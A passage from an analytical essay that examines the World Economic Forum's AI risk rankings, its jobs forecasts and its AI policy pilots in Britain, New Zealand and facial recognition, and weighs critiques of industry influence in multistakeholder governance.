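These studies weaken the claim that AI was about to overwhelm the 2024 elections, but they don't show that the respondents were wrong to rank misinformation first, since most misinformation doesn't involve AI. The studies also have gaps, because researchers can count viral posts more easily than messages in private groups, and election results are weak evidence of whether voters have lost trust in what they see.

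In the 2026 edition, the Forum says deepfakes were "still a relatively new phenomenon" in the 2024 elections and have since spread and become more influential. It lists recent elections in seven countries, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Argentina, where fabricated content circulated. The list shows that the problem is widespread, but not that it changed many votes. The only evidence of scale in that passage is a finding that 87% of people in Britain worry about deepfakes affecting elections, which is another measure of perception.

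### Objections to the rankings

Critics of the survey often begin with its respondents, who come from the Forum's own circles. The Forum publishes their region, age, gender and type of employer but not their field of expertise, so readers can't tell how many know much about AI. The contributors to the report's text are also a select group. They include risk officers from Nestlé, Volkswagen, Aramco and dozens of other large companies, and some from UN agencies, according to the acknowledgements in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The report's advisory board is more academic and includes the head of Oxfam International, but it also has members from the insurer Zurich and the insurance broker Marsh, which were partners on earlier editions and make money from managing risk.

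It isn't clear that this skews the ranking towards business. In the 2026 survey, respondents from companies, governments, universities and civil society broadly agreed on the main two-year risks. But they all belong to the same network, so their agreement doesn't show what people outside it think. Business's share of the sample also fell from 48% in the 2024 edition to 38% in 2026, so a risk may move in the ranking simply because different people answered.

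A more basic problem is that readers often take a high rank to mean that something is likely to happen. The Forum once asked separately about likelihood and impact, but now asks only for "likely impact (severity)". Suppose two respondents both think there is a 2% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe within ten years. One could give AI a 7 because they are imagining the catastrophe, while the other gives it a 2 because they think it probably won't happen.

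The categories also overlap and change from year to year. Job losses caused by AI could count under AI, inequality or unemployment. In the 2024 edition, "technological power concentration" came 12th on both lists. In its *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum folded it into an economic category about strategic resources and technologies. Respondents worried about a few firms controlling AI must now give one score for both that and control of minerals. The Forum also changed "cyber insecurity" to "cyber espionage and warfare" in 2025 and moved cybercrime elsewhere, then restored the old name in 2026.

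COVID-19 is the best-known test of how well the survey anticipates risks. In the edition of 15 January 2020, respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and left them out of the top ten for likelihood. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency 15 days later. The next year, respondents ranked infectious diseases first for impact, but by 2026 the risk had fallen to 27th on the two-year horizon. This is only one case, and the Forum did point out in the 2020 report that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic. Still, the rankings suggest that respondents follow recent events more than they anticipate new ones. AI's 30th place on the two-year horizon is therefore weak evidence that its near-term risk is low.

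The Forum answers that the survey measures perception. In the preface to the 2026 edition, Zahidi writes that the report "does not offer predictions" but describes possible futures so that people can prevent or manage them. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the ranking as a failed forecast. A survey of what influential people fear is worth having, since their fears affect what they spend money on. But the Forum doesn't always present the results as perceptions. Its *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) called misinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces", without saying in that sentence who thought so.

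### What employers expect

In its 2026 chapter on AI, the Forum cites "one estimate" that 170 million jobs will be created and 92 million lost worldwide by 2030, for a net gain of 78 million. This estimate is the Forum's own, from the latest edition of its jobs report, the *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, published in January 2025. The Forum contrasts it with a warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years.

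For that report, the Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies, with a total of over 14 million workers. It asked them which trends would change their business by 2030, which jobs they expected to grow or shrink, and how they planned to respond. It combined the answers with employment data from the International Labour Organization to produce estimates for about 1.2 billion jobs. The 170 million new jobs equal 14% of that total, and the 92 million lost jobs equal 8%.

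These totals combine the effects of AI with those of the energy transition, ageing populations, trade barriers and slower growth. The jobs that employers expected to grow most in absolute numbers include farm workers, delivery drivers and construction workers. For AI and information processing alone, the Forum estimated 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost, a net gain of 2 million. In its risk report, the Forum writes that 86% of "companies worldwide" expect AI to transform their business, although the figure describes only the employers in the survey. It gives the larger job totals directly after this statistic, which makes them look like a forecast of what AI will do.

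The totals also depend heavily on the method. The 2023 edition estimated a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, from a dataset of 673 million. The change to an estimated gain of 78 million less than two years later probably reflects the larger dataset and different employer expectations more than any change in the technology.

The survey is better evidence of employers' own plans. In the 2025 report, 77% planned to train staff to work with AI, and about two in five expected to cut jobs where AI could do the work. Managers know their own budgets and hiring plans, so these answers are worth taking seriously, especially for the next year or two. But companies have reason to talk more readily about training than about layoffs, and they may drop either plan if the technology improves faster than they expected. The survey also misses companies that don't exist yet and gives little insight into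 very small firms or informal work, which employs more than half of the world's workers. A net gain in jobs would also be little help to an office clerk who loses a job in one country while a farm hires workers in another.

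## The Forum's influence on governments and industry's part in it

The Forum's surveys may influence what officials worry about. Through its policy pilots, the Forum tries to influence their actions more directly, by having a government test guidance that the government and the Centre drafted together. Projects on buying AI in Britain, regulating it in New Zealand and using facial recognition produced enough documents to compare the plans with the results.

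### How a pilot should work

The World Economic Forum's *Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI* (2020), a white paper on the New Zealand project, sets out a four-stage schedule. During scoping, from September to December 2019, the project team would gather people with an interest in the subject and identify the main issues. During co-design, in the first half of 2020, this group would choose a focus and draft guidance. Testing would take up the second half of the year. Scaling would begin in January 2021, when the Forum would encourage other governments to adopt the revised guidance.

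Testing distinguishes a pilot from an ordinary report, because a draft that looks sensible in a workshop can fail when a busy official tries to use it. Testing also requires the most work from the host government, which has to find a team, a real project and time. Companies can do most of their part during co-design, so even a pilot that stops early leaves a text that they helped to write.

### Buying AI in Britain

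The British project got furthest. In 2019 the government's Office for AI and the Forum launched draft guidelines for public bodies that buy AI and planned to start testing them that autumn, according to Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement*. The Forum's web page on the trial, *Pilot*, names the Food Standards Agency and the business department as participants. The government published the final guidelines on 8 June 2020, and the Forum released a longer toolkit for other countries the same month.

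The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) list ten things for buyers to consider. For example, a department that wants software to sort the thousands of letters it gets each week should first check that it has usable data, and bring together people who understand the service, the technology, the contract and the ethics. It should assess the risks and benefits before inviting bids, and repeat the assessment at points where it could still cancel the project.

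The invitation to bid should describe the problem, that letters reach the wrong team, and let suppliers propose a solution. The department should favour a system whose results its own staff and other suppliers can interpret, so that it doesn't come to depend on one company. It should also require staff training and keep testing the system after installation.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI Procurement* advises central government departments, though other public bodies may follow it. It closely resembles the World Economic Forum's toolkit *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). Both contain the claim that government spending can "create a fair, competitive market, which leads to better AI systems". The shared wording is good evidence that the Forum's project reached official policy. It is weaker evidence that the Forum led the government to these ideas, since a fellow from the government's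 Office for AI was one of the toolkit's lead authors.

The UK government still directed buyers to the guidelines on its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2025) page, dated 29 January 2025. In February 2025 it updated PPN 017, *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023), a notice that applies to all central departments and their agencies. In the notice, the government asks commercial teams to take note of the guidelines when they buy AI services, and describes the guidelines as joint guidance from the Cabinet Office, the Office for AI and the Forum.

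Of the three cases, this one has the clearest trace of the Forum's work in government policy. But the update changed no policy, and a citation doesn't show how many buyers use the guidelines. The guidelines also predate ChatGPT, and the notice covers generative AI mainly through its own advice and sample questions for suppliers.

In *Buying AI* (2024), the British Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy, including the 2020 guidelines, from the viewpoint of English councils. It concluded that councils had no "clear or comprehensive account of how to procure AI in the public interest". The documents used more than 50 terms for benefits to society, 14 of them related to fairness, and gave little practical help with questioning suppliers. The institute also noted that the 2020 guidelines didn't explicitly warn that a system which keeps learning may start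 to behave differently or drift beyond its original purpose.

This is only a partial test of the guidelines, because the government wrote them for central departments and the main finding is about all 16 documents together. Still, a council that followed the 2020 text carefully would have had to work out for itself how to get test data from a reluctant supplier.

The Forum also planned pilots of the toolkit in the United Arab Emirates and Colombia, and its *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) reports two in Brazil, with the São Paulo metro and the Hospital das Clínicas. The Forum called the results successful, but it was assessing its own toolkit.

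### New Zealand's unfinished pilot

New Zealand had no national AI strategy when it joined the Forum's regulation project in 2019, and it wanted advice from international experts. Under the project, the government would hold a national conversation to earn public trust in AI, build its own expertise in AI regulation, and find a way to weigh the risks and benefits of the AI systems it used. The Forum stressed that the conversation had to include Māori and respect the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding document.

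The team held workshops in Wellington in October 2019 and San Francisco in January 2020, then replaced the rest with webinars because of the pandemic. In the June 2020 white paper, the Forum wrote that it had produced "frameworks and guidelines" on all three subjects and would test them next, beginning in New Zealand.

In February 2022, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (2022) wrote in reply to a member of the public that the New Zealand pilot had ended in July 2021 and "did not progress to the stage of developing a governance framework" or to public consultation. The ministry attributed this to COVID-19 and added that New Zealand had not signed up to any AI commitments or standards through the Forum.

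The Forum and the ministry seem to disagree about whether a framework ever existed. The Forum probably meant the outlines in its own paper, while the ministry probably meant a framework the government had developed for use. The missing consultation matters more, because a national conversation was the first of the project's three subjects.

The pandemic may have contributed to the failure, but it probably wasn't the only reason. In July 2020 the government still launched an Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments on how public agencies use algorithms, after consulting on its own draft. It published its first national AI strategy in July 2025, four years after the pilot ended.

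### Facial recognition at airports and in policing

The Forum began its facial recognition work in April 2019 with a project on airports and other places where a traveller's face could replace a ticket. *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (World Economic Forum, 2020) lists Groupe ADP, which runs the Paris airports, and SNCF, the French railway company, as potential buyers in the first working group. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IDEMIA and IN Groupe took part as suppliers. The group also included members of the French parliament, academics, civil society groups and AFNOR Certification, a French certification body, and Japan joined later.

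The group wrote principles that would protect passengers fairly well if airports followed them. Passengers should, for instance, give explicit consent and always have a reasonable alternative. Tokyo's Narita airport then used a questionnaire to assess its own boarding system, working with NEC, the system's supplier.

The last step was certification. An auditor would visit the organisation, interview staff and check the evidence. The organisation would pay, and it would have to deal with any major failure before receiving a certificate, which would last a year.

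AFNOR proposed auditing how an organisation manages facial recognition rather than auditing the algorithm, because there was no agreement on how accurate a working system must be or how to measure fairness. An airport could therefore earn the certificate by showing good procedures for handling bias, without an independent audit of the software.

In its press release, the World Economic Forum (2020) called the toolkit "tested", based on one airport's assessment of itself. AFNOR's audit still needed volunteers. The Forum later said this part of the work had concluded in December 2020, the month it published the scheme. There is no public sign that AFNOR has issued a certificate since.

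The police project had a broader trial. The Forum worked on *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022) with the international police organisation INTERPOL, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the Netherlands Police. They drafted nine principles and a questionnaire. Six police agencies from Brazil, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden then had four months to complete the questionnaire and comment. All but the Brazilian agency already used facial recognition in their operations.

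The agencies agreed that a trained examiner should review the results of every search, and that even a reviewed match is only a lead for investigators to check. They found it harder to explain their use of the technology to the public, and their training varied widely.

UNICRI describes the trial as a check on whether the framework was useful and complete. The partners did not ask for feedback on whether the agencies complied with the principles. In the foreword, the partners wrote that the framework works in practice. The trial had given them evidence that police could use the questionnaire, but not that using it would prevent wrongful arrests.

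When the partners published the final version in November 2022, they were still only encouraging adoption. One of the six agencies, the New Zealand Police, has since adopted its own policy, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2024). It requires a significant delay between collecting footage and analysing it, and the police audit themselves, according to *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* by the public broadcaster RNZ. The pilot may have contributed to the policy, but the police had also commissioned an independent review from the academics Nessa Lynch and Andrew Chen, published in 2021.

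### NIST, the OECD and the UN

The Forum also tries to reach governments through the bodies that advise them. In 2021 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on its planned framework for managing AI risk. One of the documents it received was the workbook from the Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*. This shows that the Forum wanted NIST to read the workbook, but anyone could comment, so it doesn't show that NIST used it.

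The OECD lists *AI Procurement-in-a-box* in its database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and its public sector innovation observatory hosts the 2022 follow-up. This makes the toolkit easier for officials to find, but it isn't an endorsement.

The Forum's relationship with the UN is closer. A UN institute helped to write the police framework, and the two organisations have had a formal partnership since June 2019, when António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Schwab met at the UN's headquarters for the signing. The agreement covered six areas of work towards the UN's development goals, including digital cooperation, the area closest to AI.

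That September, hundreds of civil society organisations asked Guterres to end the agreement. They called it a "corporate capture" of the UN and objected to giving multinational companies privileged access to an institution that belongs to states and their citizens. The agreement gave the Forum no vote at the UN and created no AI rules, but few unions or campaigning groups have a comparable agreement.

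### The case against multistakeholder governance

In *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018), former UN official Harris Gleckman develops the wider objection that multistakeholder bodies displace states, which the public can at least try to hold responsible. Treaty negotiations have settled rules about who takes part, how they decide and who must carry out the result, whereas the organiser of a multistakeholder group usually picks the participants. Companies gain a role in public decisions without taking on a government's duties, and the people most affected may not get a seat.

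Desmond McNeill, of the University of Oslo, emphasises the lack of accountability. A minister who approves a bad AI system may have to answer to parliament, and voters can remove the government, but they have no similar power over the Forum or the companies in its working groups.

Both arguments are mainly about global governance, and critics have paid much less attention to the Forum's AI guidance. But the guidance contains examples of what worries them. In the New Zealand white paper, the World Economic Forum repeats its view that states often can't regulate alone, and one of the paper's three lead authors was a fellow from Salesforce. The police project ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. This can make people more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whose comments changed the text.

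These criticisms are separate from the conspiracy theories about the "Great Reset", the Forum's name for a 2020 campaign to rebuild economies after COVID-19. Their proponents claim that a secret elite planned or exploited the pandemic to abolish private property and set up a world government, but there is no evidence for this. Gleckman's argument concerns published agreements and named participants, so readers can check it.

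### Who wrote the rules for buying AI

The procurement toolkit is the best case for testing the accusation of industry influence. Besides paying partner fees and lending fellows, companies helped run the project, and the software company Splunk convened workshops for it.

The World Economic Forum names five lead authors. One came from the Office for AI, one from the Forum and one from Deloitte, and one was a student fellow. The fifth was Splunk's director of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Five more Splunk employees contributed, along with people from Google Cloud, Salesforce, Deloitte and techUK, a trade association. Other contributors included many officials, researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and the head of AI Global, a non-profit.

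No one on the list represents a trade union, although the toolkit treats job losses as a risk that buyers should consider. The list also has no one representing benefit claimants or people whom an automated police system might wrongly flag.

Parts of the text suit suppliers. The Forum argues that sensible guidelines can overcome governments' reluctance to buy AI and "open new markets for companies". It recommends engaging vendors "early and frequently", and suggests letting them comment on the criteria for judging bids. It adds safeguards, such as advertising meetings with vendors widely and admitting every interested company. The UK government is stricter in its own version, warning officials not to write a technical specification that suits a particular supplier.

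Other parts of the toolkit go against suppliers' interests. It recommends open standards, royalty-free licences, and contracts that let someone other than the vendor maintain and audit the system, all of which make it harder for a vendor to lock in its customers.

Industry therefore seems to have had more influence on the question the guidelines address than on their individual answers. The Forum called the project "Unlocking Public Sector AI", and the guidelines apply once officials have decided that AI could solve their problem. They do include advice to buyers to stay open to other technologies, but a union or a claimants' group would probably have spent more time on when a government shouldn't automate a decision at all. Deloitte's web page *Guidelines for AI procurement in government* promotes the guidelines partly as a way to "accelerate AI adoption in the public sector".

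### How good the replies are

The Forum's defenders can answer that its guidance is voluntary and that governments choose what to adopt. New Zealand's example supports them, because the country took part for nearly two years and left without adopting any commitments. That outcome is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Gleckman's argument, that multistakeholder bodies displace states.

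However, voluntary guidance can gain force later. Once the British government had issued the procurement guidelines under its own name, a civil servant who ignored them might have had to explain why. One of the four possible uses the World Economic Forum lists for its airport audit is for legislators to make it compulsory. If that happened, companies would have helped to write a legal requirement before any parliament had debated it. Legislators could still change the text, but they would start from a draft that the industry found acceptable.

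Companies' expertise only partly justifies their role in the Forum's work. Police forces that used facial recognition knew why an examiner has to check each match, and their knowledge improved the framework. But the airport working group left out an audit of the algorithms, where technical knowledge would have been most useful, even though four technology suppliers were members. Officials could also have learned from Splunk's engineers without having its government affairs director as a lead author.

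The Forum's defenders can also point out that unions and civil society take part. The head of the International Trade Union Confederation sat on the steering committee of the Forum's 2021 AI alliance, and civil society groups joined both facial recognition projects. Their influence is harder to establish. For the police framework, the Forum counts 64 people in the wider project community, but only ten organisations and experts commented on the draft principles. The Forum could settle part of this argument by publishing the comments it receives on each draft, naming those willing to be identified, and explaining which comments it accepted.
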